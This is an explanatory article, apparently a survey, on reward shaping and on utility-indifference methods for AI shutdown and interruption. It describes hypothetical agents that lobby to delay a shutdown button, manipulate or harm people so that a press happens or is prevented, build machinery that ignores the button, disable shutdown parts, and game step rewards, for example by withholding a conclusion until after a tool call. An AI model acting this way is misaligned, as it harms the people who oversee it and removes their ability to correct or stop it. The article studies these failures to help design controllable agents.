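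The advice still has to fade at a speed that suits its quality. On the small grid, it worked best to remove bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. People who don't know how good their advice is can't choose between these speeds in advance, although the agent should eventually recover from either choice.

### Correcting only the harmful part

Agents rarely score in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* unless a bonus makes them explore. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the corrections PBIM, GRM and PIES on an RND bonus in this game in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, and none beat the uncorrected bonus.

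PBIM failed because the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with every step until the end of the episode. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 640-step episode requires a penalty of about 620 at the end. Episodes in *Montezuma's Revenge* can last 4,500 steps, which raises the penalty to more than 10¹⁹. The agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored. GRM did best when it cancelled each bonus after one step, but it still scored significantly less than plain RND. PIES did well at first, then got worse as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

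PBIM and GRM cancel the whole net gain from the bonus, and PIES eventually removes the bonus. Neither step is always necessary, since some bonuses, such as the bonus of 2 in the loop example, do no harm. Forbes, Wang and colleagues therefore designed Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) to change the bonus only when it would alter the agent's choice.

ADOPS uses separate estimates of how much task reward and how much bonus the agent can expect. If an action is worse for the task but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is slightly worse again. If an action is good for the task but the bonus would make it look worse than the alternatives, ADOPS raises the bonus. Otherwise, it leaves the bonus unchanged.

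For example, with the bonus of 3 for entering B, going back to A once before finishing is worth 10.8, and finishing at once is worth 10. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.8 from the reward for going back, so finishing at once is better again. With a bonus of 2, finishing at once is already better, so ADOPS changes nothing. This is consistent with the theorem that only potential-based terms are safe in every environment, because ADOPS calculates its correction from the values in a specific environment.

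That calculation is exact only if the values are exact, but ADOPS uses the agent's own estimates of them under its current policy. The proof assumes that these estimates become accurate, and that training won't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Early estimates are poor, so a variant called ADOPES starts with no correction and phases it in during training.

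Over 20 runs per method, ADOPES scored higher than plain RND (p = 0.038, so equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 4 times in 100). This is modest evidence that ADOPES is better, because Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested three versions of ADOPS and report a significant improvement over RND for only this one. The evidence that ADOPS outperforms PIES is much stronger, as all three versions scored higher than PIES with p below 0.0001.

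### When exploring is worth it without a bonus

Novelty bonuses are a rough substitute for the value of information, which an ideal planner would calculate directly. Suppose an agent has ten pulls left on two slot machines. One always pays 5. The other, which the agent has never tried, is equally likely to always pay 8 or always pay nothing. A pull on the untried machine pays 4 on average, so an agent with one pull left should choose the known machine. With ten pulls left, it should try the other machine first and then keep to whichever is better. This earns 4 + 9 × (½ × 8 + ½ × 5) = 62.5 on average, compared with 50 for never trying it.

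A Bayes-adaptive agent plans in this way by treating its own beliefs as part of the state. It has no reason to watch random images, because nothing it learns from them would improve a later choice. The potential in a potential-based term can also depend on these beliefs, so designers can reward such an agent for learning something without changing its best policy. But exact planning over beliefs takes too much computation in an environment as large as a video game. RND takes little computation because it measures only how unfamiliar something is, not whether knowing about it would be useful.

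### Language models and agents

The same problem arises when designers reward a language model for steps towards an answer. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) names three features of modern training that affect whether the guarantees hold: stored experience, approximate value estimates and reward normalisation. If stored experience includes rewards from an older version of the bonus, for instance, later deductions no longer match them.

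Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, normalises rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A true potential-based term would not affect these scores. All attempts start from the same problem, so the term would change their totals by the same amount, and subtracting the average would remove it. The step rewards used in practice are only loosely related to such a term.

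In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each step is a command called a tactic. If the whole proof works, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. Training subtracts the group's success rate from these scores and adds the result to the normalised reward for the whole proof.

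With 64 attempts per problem, rewarding both tactics and complete proofs raised one model's success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 56.7% to 59.2%, about twice the gain from rewarding only complete proofs. Its rate on a second benchmark, ProofNet, stayed at about 19%. Rewarding only tactics left the MiniF2F rate at 56.8%, so the tactic rewards were useful only when combined with the reward for complete proofs.

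Kim and Yun call their method a "discrete approximation" of potential-based shaping, in which the potential is the probability that the model can complete the proof from its current state. But the scores are fixed numbers, not differences between estimated probabilities. Each score also affects only its own tactic, because adding up later rewards made training unstable. Without that sum, the gains and losses don't cancel, so the theorem doesn't apply. A model might gain by splitting a successful proof into more tactics, although average proof length stayed stable during training. Kim and Yun acknowledge that the fixed scores are somewhat sensitive to the model and dataset.

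*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward for using a tool on the actual difference it makes to the model's score. The model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. During training, it gives a quick answer before using the tool and another afterwards, each scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first, so a crop that corrects a wrong answer earns 2, one that spoils a right answer earns −2, and one that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.

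They compared this with rewarding the sum of the two scores, which a model can raise by writing its conclusion before it has used the tool. Under the sum, the model's accuracy during training rose fastest at first but ended below that of a model rewarded only for final answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% with the sum and 72.0% with the difference.

But normalisation distorts the difference. Suppose a crop changes nothing in seven of eight attempts and turns a right answer wrong in the eighth. The average is −0.25, so each of the seven useless crops is above average and gets a normalised score of about +0.38. The effect is limited because Feng and colleagues weight this part of the training signal at only 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer. They also give unneeded crops no credit for the final answer.

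The model's own reasoning produces the first answer, so the agent can affect the starting value, which is a more basic departure from the theorem. Feng and colleagues describe the difference as "more resistant" to gaming, and it does remove the gain from writing a conclusion early. But a model that could have answered correctly without the tool can earn 2 instead of 0 by withholding its conclusion until after the crop.

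## How does a compensating payment make an agent indifferent to an event?

The corrections described so far protect whatever behaviour is already best for the agent. If that behaviour is to block the off switch, designers have to change it without disturbing the rest of the agent's goal.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed a way to do this for an AI whose goals nobody fully understands. In its example, a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. The threat alone achieves little, because a very capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to take those extra steps, and leaving them out would make its plan simpler and less likely to fail.

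Setting the value of destruction by hand would require knowing how much the AI values turning against people, and anyone who knew that could simply lower it. Armstrong's method only requires designers to be able to read and change the AI's utility function. It uses a chance event, X, with two outcomes, 0 and 1. Take all the possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Let U₀ be the average utility of those with outcome 0, weighted by probability, and U₁ the average of those with outcome 1. The utility u of each world with outcome 1 then becomes

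v = u − U₁ + U₀

and all other utilities stay the same. If the averages are 10 for outcome 0 and 4 for outcome 1, every world with outcome 1 gains 6. Both averages are now 10, and Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X no longer depend on how likely each outcome is. The worlds with outcome 1 keep their order, since a world worth 5 now counts for 11 and one worth 3 counts for 9. The designers can then connect the explosives to X so that outcome 1 almost certainly sets them off.

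Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X, partly because its probabilities stay constant and partly to keep the AI from knowing that one outcome is impossible. If the AI knew that, it would have to divide zero by zero to average over the worlds with that outcome, because their total probability would be zero.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent has a reason to manipulate its teachers, because it judges future values by its present ones.

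### A model of shutdown

People press a shutdown button in response to what an agent does, so the agent can influence the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues model this in three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, a₂, such as shutting down.

The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards proper shutdown. They want to combine these into a single function that meets five requirements:

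1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if there is no press and gives the agent a fixed payoff, c, for shutting down after one. As the coffee robot showed, the agent then tries to prevent a press if c is too low and to cause one if c is too high. The first two theorems in the paper prove this. According to the first, an agent prefers to make a press less likely if

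c < v − (p × cost) / δ

Here v is the value of the manipulative action if the button is not pressed, and the cost is the value of the normal action in that same case minus v. The probability that the button is not pressed is p under the normal action and p + δ under the manipulative one. When the coffee robot can disable the button, this gives 9 − (½ × 1) / ½ = 8, the lower end of the range given earlier.

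The second theorem shows that there is also an upper limit, above which the agent prefers to make a button press more likely. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

A fixed payoff between the two limits stops working when the agent's prospects change, as happened when the coffee was worth 20. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. If the agent suffered a loss instead, it would have a reason to cause shutdown.

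### The compensating term

Their solution, a variation on Armstrong's, is to replace the fixed payoff with one that follows the agent's expectations. The agent gets U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a₁) if there is one. To make the two cases equally good, f must satisfy

E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S + f(a₁) | press; a₁]

where the vertical bar means "given". Once the agent has taken its first action, f(a₁) is a fixed amount, so it can come out of the average:

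f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first half of the payment is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected to get without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second half is a penalty equal to what it expects to get from U_S after a press, which removes its reason to cause one. Because of the penalty, the programmers also don't have to choose the level of U_S carefully. If they add 100 to every value of U_S, the penalty grows by 100 and the agent's total stays the same.

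Suppose a proper shutdown scores 3 under U_S, and the coffee robot has four possible first actions:

| First action | Chance of a press | U_N if no press | U_S if pressed | Payment, f | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Make the button unreliable | 1% | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 99% | 9.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Accept an order worth 20 | 50% | 20 | 3 | 17 | 20 |

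In each row, the total after a press equals the value without one, so the chance of a press doesn't change the robot's expected total. The robot takes the larger order because it is better work, and the payment rises to match that order's value, which solves the lottery problem.

The programmers can work out what the agent will do after a press from U_S alone, and then calculate the payment f. This avoids circularity, even though f depends on that second action and the agent's utility function includes f, because the agent gets f(a₁) whichever second action it chooses. If it left the button alone at first, shutting down is worth 3 + 7 = 10 and refusing is worth, say, 0 + 7 = 7, so the gap is 3 with or without the payment.

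For the same reason, an agent that observes a press acts exactly as if U_S were its only goal, which is the paper's third theorem. By the fourth theorem, the agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | no press; a₁] and won't give up any of that value to change the probability of a press. The proof follows the pattern in the table. The expected total is the same with or without a press, so the probability of a press doesn't affect it.

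The fifth theorem follows from the fourth. The agent chooses its first action exactly as it would if it maximised U_N and were certain that nobody would press the button. If nobody does, it also chooses its second action to maximise U_N.

The compensating term therefore meets the first requirement. It meets the fifth if "maximises U_N" can mean maximising U_N on the assumption that no press will come. It does not meet the fourth, and Soares and colleagues also found cases where it gives the agent a new reason to cause or prevent a press.

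### Bob's walk across London

The 2025 online post *Why corrigibility is hard and important* reproduces a book's discussion of why shutdown buttons are difficult. One reader replied that a version of Armstrong's method already solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals, and gave a walk across London as an example.

Bob is heading for Tower Bridge, where he will get £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. If anyone presses the button on Alice's radio transmitter, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. A device then records where he is, estimates how long each journey would take, and adjusts his reward so that he expects the same total as before.

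Suppose the press comes at 8 p.m., when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral. He would have reached the bridge with 220 minutes left and earned £220. He will reach the cathedral with 210 minutes left, so he gets £210 plus a payment of £10. If the cathedral had been 10 minutes nearer than the bridge, he would have had to pay £10 instead. Either way, he gains nothing by grabbing the transmitter or by keeping Alice away from it.

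Bob also doesn't prepare for a press. Suppose a different route would add one minute to his walk to the bridge but take him much closer to the cathedral. If nobody presses the button, the detour costs him £1. If somebody does, the payment brings his total up to what he would have earned at the bridge, which the detour also lowers by £1. He therefore takes the fastest route to the bridge even if a press is almost certain, as the fifth theorem would predict.

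The people paying Bob could write out the rule for every time and place in advance, or work out the payment afterwards from a record of his walk, so the device doesn't have to calculate anything on the spot. If traffic changes during the day, the rule uses the conditions at the time of the press. This differs from f(a₁), which averages over everything that might happen after the agent's first action.

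### Changing the reward or the policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke also calculate the payment at the moment of the change. Their agent maximises one reward, R, up to some time and a different reward, R′, from then on. Just after the change, it receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected from that point under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. For Bob, these are £220 and £210.

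The agent provably acts optimally for the old reward R before the change and for the new reward R′ afterwards. Before the change, it expects V(R′) from its later rewards and V*(R) − V(R′) from the payment. The two V(R′) terms cancel, leaving V*(R), so it plans as though the old reward would last. It will even make investments whose returns under R would come only after the change. Once it has received the payment, only R′ can affect its choices.

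Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that these calculations must use the agent's own beliefs, even where they are wrong. Suppose Bob correctly believes the cathedral is 30 minutes away, but thinks the bridge is 20 minutes away when it is really 40. A device that used the true times would deduct £10. Bob would then expect £200 after a press and £220 without one, so he would have a reason to prevent the press.

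Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gave a formula that also covers a change of policy. If people want to change an agent's reward from R₀ to R₁ and its policy from π₀ to π₁, they should pay it

V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

where V is the agent's own estimate of its future reward under each policy. If only the reward changes, this is the same sort of payment as Bob's. If only the policy changes, R₀ and R₁ are the same, and the payment depends on whether the agent's estimates take account of the policy it follows.

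### Learners that need no payment

Interrupting a robot temporarily changes its policy but not its reward function. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which makes sorting look better to the robot, although the designers consider carrying more important.

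Deleting the interrupted attempts from the robot's training data can introduce its own bias. For example, if people mostly interrupt an action when it is going badly, the remaining data would make that action look too good.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own choices. When a person gives the signal, the robot follows a separate interruption policy, such as returning indoors. What the robot learns from an interruption depends on its training method.

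Suppose the robot has just gone outside, for no immediate reward. It estimates the value of carrying a box from there at 10 and of returning empty-handed at 2. It would carry a box, but a person makes it return. With γ at 0.9, Q-learning moves its estimate for going outside towards 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot took it. Methods like this are called off-policy. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the robot actually took, so it moves the estimate towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. After enough interruptions, a robot trained with Sarsa will avoid going outside.

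The general formula gives the payment for each method. For Q-learning it is zero, because the estimate would be the same without the interruption. For Sarsa it is

C = αγ[Q(intended action) − Q(forced action)]

where α is the fraction of the way that each update moves the estimate. If α is 0.1, the payment is 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 0.72, exactly the amount by which the interruption lowered the updated estimate.

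Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This must hold for any interruption policy and any rule about when to interrupt. They prove that Q-learning meets this definition and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa meets it if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced.

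The counterexample for Sarsa has two states. In the first, the agent can stay and get 0.9 per step, or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, moving is worth 2 without interruptions and staying is worth 1.8. If the agent obeys the interruption signal at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

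The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa require an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. They also require the agent to keep trying every action, which it cannot do if people always stop it in the same place. For example, a robot cannot learn what is outside if people always turn it back at the door.

The agent must therefore sometimes ignore the signal, although the probability of this can shrink towards zero. In one schedule that satisfies the proofs, the agent ignores the signal at step t with probability c / log t, where c is at most 1. If c is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the probability is still about 7% at step one million. A smaller c lowers it in proportion. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether the probability can shrink faster without losing the guarantee.

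A weaker theorem covers an ideal agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. If the agent explores and obeys interruptions on suitable schedules, its own policy's average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero, despite repeated interruptions. Great capability therefore does not in itself make a learner resist interruption, though the theorem covers only one specially designed agent.

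Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe. GRPO, which is used to train language models, is one of these methods. Orseau and Armstrong also set aside scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. People would want the agent to prepare for these, but an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to.

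### An agent that foresees the press

Q-learning needs no payment because it estimates values as if the agent will always take the best next action. An agent that plans with a model of the world may predict that people will press a button and work out how to stop them. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) built a simulator for such planning agents. The simulated agents have an exact model of their small world and search every possible course of action.

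The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. In each step, it can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining capacity on lobbying. People gradually turn against petrol cars and press a button at the end of the sixth step, unless lobbying changes the date. After the press, the reward for each petrol car is −2.

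The agent gives up one car, worth 2, for each step it lobbies. If lobbying delays the press by a whole step, the agent earns 20 from petrol cars in that step instead of 10 from electric ones. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. When lobbying was most effective, the agent postponed the press until after the end of the run.

Holtman first tried raising the reward for electric cars after the button press. At 2 per car, the lobbying stopped. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, as the theorems about fixed payoffs would suggest. People would have to find the right reward before starting the agent, because if they chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could gain by lobbying to influence the choice.

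Holtman then added a payment at the moment of the press:

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

R_N is the reward before the press and R_S is the reward after it, and both values are calculated from the state of the world at the moment of the press. With 19 steps left and γ at 0.9, petrol production would have been worth about 173 and electric production is worth about 86.5, so the payment is about 86.5. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the five lobbying strengths Holtman tested, which ranged from 0.2 to 5 steps of delay per lobbying action.

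To calculate the payment, the agent must predict two futures from the same state. In one, it continues with its old reward as if nobody had pressed the button, and in the other it switches to the new reward. The first future never happens, so the agent cannot check that prediction. Holtman argues that the method still works for a learning agent with an imperfect model, as long as its estimates at any one time are consistent with each other. If the agent overestimates what petrol cars would have earned, the payment is too large, but the agent already expected that much from carrying on, so it has no incentive to cause a press.

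The term from Soares and colleagues doesn't work in this simulation. It requires the expected value of U_N given no press, but Holtman's agent often knows that a press is coming. Computing that value then means averaging over futures with zero probability, which leads to the division by zero that Armstrong warned about in 2010. When Holtman set the undefined values to zero, the agent lobbied again. Starting both predictions from the state at the press avoids the problem.

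Holtman proves that the corrected agent acts exactly like an R_N agent before the press and exactly like an R_S agent afterwards. At the moment of the press, its expected total is

V(R_S) + [V(R_N) − V(R_S)] = V(R_N)

A future with a press at that moment is therefore worth the same to the agent, at any earlier step, as one in which the old reward continues. Applying this argument backwards one step at a time extends the three-step model's result to tasks of any length.

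The proof requires that the agent keep its reward function unchanged, that its rewards not depend on which reward function it has, and that the rest of the world respond to it in the same way whichever one it has. An improved version of the payment requires only the first of these conditions. It calculates both values as if the agent's actual reward function were still in its computer, so a device that inspects the computer cannot make one of them artificially low.

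Soares and colleagues treat the utility function as something outside the world that nothing can alter. Holtman's agent could rewrite its reward function, but Holtman proves that it has an incentive not to change R_S in ways that would alter its behaviour after a press. Suppose it replaced R_S with a reward that favoured petrol cars. It would then build petrol cars after the press, which its current reward function scores at −20 per step, or about −173 in total. Adding the payment of 86.5 gives −86.5, compared with 173 if it leaves R_S alone. A large enough gain from elsewhere could still outweigh this loss.

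Holtman also added a term to make the agent protect equipment that it will need only after the press. In one simulation, a process was going to disable electric car production at the tenth step, and the agent could prevent this at the third step by building one car fewer. With the payment alone, the agent didn't prevent it, for the same reason that Bob takes no detour. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 to the reward before the press, to apply whenever the agent could earn less than 5 under R_S. The agent then built one car fewer and protected the equipment. Because the penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, it gives the agent no new reason to lobby.

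## What new incentives does the compensating payment create?

The compensating payment is meant to remove an agent's incentive to control whether its button is pressed. But the size of the payment depends on things the agent can influence, and the payment makes the agent indifferent to anything that matters only after a press.

### Pressing the button on bad news

Soares and colleagues found one problem in their formula. In their example, an agent is about to see a coin toss. Under its normal goal, U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch, or it can first build a tiny arm that will press its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

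By their fourth theorem, the agent ranks these actions by E[U_N | no press; a₁], the value it expects under its normal goal given that the button stays up:

Watch: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

Build the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

With the arm in place, an unpressed button implies that the coin landed heads. The agent builds the arm even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

The extra 5 comes from the payment, which must raise the agent's total after a press to 10, its average total when the button isn't pressed. If a proper shutdown scores 3, the payment is 7. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets 3 + 7 = 10 instead of 0.

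This works at any odds. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 1,000 is a bad buy, but an agent that arranges a press whenever the ticket loses will value it at 999. An agent that cannot reach its own button may have a reason to do damage after every disappointing outcome so that someone else presses it, as it may when a fixed payoff is too high.

The agent can also gain by preventing a press. If an existing arm presses the button on heads, leaving the arm in place is worth 0 and removing it is worth 5. Likewise, if people tend to shut the agent down when it receives what its flawed goal counts as very good news, the agent has a reason to change that tendency.

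Philosophers call this sort of behaviour managing the news. In Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, evidential decision theory recommends acts that indicate good outcomes, while causal decision theory recommends acts that promote them. Given that the button stays up, the arm indicates heads but doesn't promote it. Soares and colleagues noticed the resemblance and suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but left the details to future work.

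### Two repairs

With the arm in place, anyone who learns that nothing pressed the button can infer that the coin landed heads. But holding the button up doesn't change the coin's odds. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention, and this one is written do(no press). E[U_N | do(no press)] is 5 with or without the arm.

The intervention has to replace the conditioning in the whole objective, not just in the payment. If only the payment uses the intervention, the agent gets a total of 5 after a press but still gets 10 when the coin lands heads. The arm is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, so the agent still builds it.

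A method called causal indifference uses the intervention throughout. In the version that Carey and Everitt (2023) give in *Human Control*, the agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

A plan's score is what it would achieve under the normal goal if something held the button up, plus what it would achieve under the shutdown goal if something forced the button down. Changing the real chance of a press affects neither part.

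Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes how a chance event could produce these interventions. Before anyone can press the button, a hidden three-sided die is rolled. If it comes up a, a mechanism stops the button from going down, and if it comes up b, a mechanism pushes the button down. Both results are rare and equally likely. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the worlds where the die comes up a or b. In those worlds, pushing the button or guarding it has no effect, so the agent has no reason to do either.

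The other repair keeps the payment but calculates it from the agent's situation at the moment of the press, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. If the coin has already landed tails, the old goal is worth 0 from then on, so the payment brings the total after the press to 0. The arm is then worth 5, the same as watching, or less than watching if building it reduces the agent's reward.

| How designers calculate the payment | Total on heads (no press) | Total on tails (press) | Value of building the arm | Value of watching |
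|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the average over cases without a press | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| By intervention, in the payment only | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| From the agent's position at the press | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

This repair works only if the calculation includes everything the agent knows by then. If the calculation left out the coin, it would give the old goal a value of 5, and the arm would be worth 7.5 again.

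In an online comment, Holtman wrote that Soares and colleagues had shown that managing the news was a problem with their own failed attempt. Holtman added that Armstrong's 2017 design was correct.

### Bad bets and resistance

Taylor's objective removes the incentive to control the button, but it makes the agent act as if it held a strange belief, that a hidden mechanism decides what happens to the button regardless of what people intend.

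For example, suppose someone is walking towards the button and is 99% likely to press it. Another agent offers a bet that wins 1 if the button stays up and loses 0.9 if it goes down, in units that both goals value equally. The bet loses 0.88 on average, but an agent that gives the two cases equal weight expects to gain ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.9 = 0.05, so it accepts.

The original payment leads to even worse bets, because the agent ranks its actions as if nobody will press the button. It will accept a bet that gains it a penny if nobody does and loses it a fortune if somebody does.

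This may be a drawback of indifference in general. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently meet two conditions at once: a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown, and sane betting when the agent chooses between actions that leave the probability of that event the same.

The other problem Taylor raises is more dangerous. Suppose people try to press the button, it fails to go down, and they resort to bombs. The agent gets credit for its normal goal only in worlds where the hidden mechanism holds the button up, so it has a reason to stop people from using the bombs, perhaps by manipulating them beforehand. Designers could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic.

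### Machines that ignore the button

An agent with no incentive to press or guard its button may still build other machines that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. The agent can make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra work.

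Suppose the extra work lowers the score under the normal goal by 1. If someone presses the button, the score under the shutdown goal is 3 when the machinery stops safely and −1,000 when it keeps running.

| Software | U_N if no press | U_S if pressed | Payment | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on command | 99 | 3 | 96 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button. A score of −1,000,000 would not change this choice, because the payment would grow to cover it. The agent prefers the action that is better under U_N, no matter how small the advantage or how much worse it is under U_S (the paper's sixth theorem).

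The result follows from indifference itself. If the agent is indifferent to a press whatever it does first, its total after a press must equal what it would have expected without one. That total therefore cannot depend on U_S, so the agent has no reason to use any resources to improve U_S. Calculating the payment at the moment of the press doesn't change this, which is why Bob took no detour towards the cathedral.

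Soares and colleagues thought this would be harder to fix than managing the news. They had asked for an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour and otherwise maximises U_N, but a pure U_N maximiser would never spend resources on the extra software. Designers therefore have to decide how much the agent should spend. If they set no limit, the agent might use huge resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

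Under causal indifference, the agent has a reason to give up one point for software that stops. The two scores add up to 99 + 3 = 102 for the software that stops and 100 − 1,000 = −900 for the software that doesn't. Carey and Everitt confirm that causally indifferent agents avoid building machines that would prevent them from obeying.

But the designers now have to choose the weights. With equal weights, the agent would give up 50 under its normal goal to gain 60 under the shutdown goal, even if the real chance of a press was 1%. Taylor notes that the weights could instead match the real probability of a press. The designers must also choose the scale of U_S carefully, which was unnecessary with the original payment.

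Holtman's penalty for losing equipment needed after a button press is another way to discourage an outcome by reducing the agent's reward. Some designs instead write the requirement to keep that equipment into the agent's goal, so that it also applies to whatever the agent's successors build.

### Deleting the payment

An agent that can rewrite its own reward might also remove the payment. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would not expect to gain or lose by doing this. The payment cancels whatever the agent expects to earn under its new reward, R′, so the agent has no reason to protect the arrangement that will govern its later behaviour.

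They suggest subtracting slightly less:

C = V*(R) − (1 − ε)V(R′)

where ε is a small positive number. The agent's total after the change is then V*(R) + εV(R′), so it gains a little from doing well under the new reward. In Bob's case, with £220 at stake under the old goal and £210 under the new one, an ε of 0.01 raises the payment from £10 to £12.10. Bob would now lose £1 from any change to himself that reduced his later earnings by £100.

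Armstrong and O'Rourke say that this makes the payment more stable and that the agent would probably still behave as their theorem describes. In their model, the change comes at a fixed time, but if Bob could influence whether someone pressed the button, the extra £2.10 would give him a small reason to cause a press. A larger ε would make him protect the payment more, but it would also give him a stronger reason to cause a press.

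The agent could also keep the payment and tamper with the estimates used to calculate it. If Bob expected a press and could convince himself that the bridge was ten minutes nearer than it is, his payment would rise by £10. The gain is limited if he must also use his estimates to find his way, because false ones would make him choose worse routes.

### Going round the button

Even an agent that gains nothing by avoiding shutdown may disable its button for some other reason. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with an agent that learns what a person wants from the person's instructions. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework for such agents.)

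The agent chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function and scores the bad outcome as +54. A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person says. The person therefore gets −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases cannot offset this, because the person never gets more than 2.

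Now suppose the risky path passes through a state where the person can order a shutdown, and the agent's code forces it to obey. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent ignores the advice. This strategy is worth 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

However, the faulty agent may find a path around that state. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a working agent would then shut down too and no work would get done. Carey therefore tries a simple form of utility indifference, in which the agent gets as much reward for shutting down as it expects to get by continuing from the button state.

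If avoiding the button state would leave the agent even slightly worse off, the agent passes through that state and the person can stop it. If avoiding the state would bring even a slight gain, the agent avoids it, and the person has no strategy with a positive expected value. Carey considers a gain as realistic as a loss, since the agent might find another use for the button's physical parts or computing resources. The same model describes an agent that removes the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown.

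The agent in this example wants the parts, and losing the button is a side effect, not a way to avoid shutdown. The payment removes the gain from avoiding shutdown, but it doesn't make the agent value the button.

Carey also considers making shutdown worth exactly as much as avoiding it. The agent would then have no preference between the two, and its choice would often be undefined. Designers could let the person break ties, but a tie would occur whenever the agent could shut down or change the probability of a shutdown. The person would have to make all those decisions, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

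### What else has to be true

Carey and Everitt set out what indifference needs to keep people in control. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The bot could ignore a request to stop, for instance by opening a new window. It could also steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop.

Carey and Everitt list three properties that together rule out such behaviour. An agent is obedient if it shuts down when the person asks. It ensures vigilance if the person always asks it to shut down when, given what they know, stopping would be better than continuing. It is cautious if shutting it down would not be expected to leave the person below some neutral level of well-being. Without caution, the agent could make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to stop it. They prove that an agent with all three properties never leaves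 the person below the neutral level on average.
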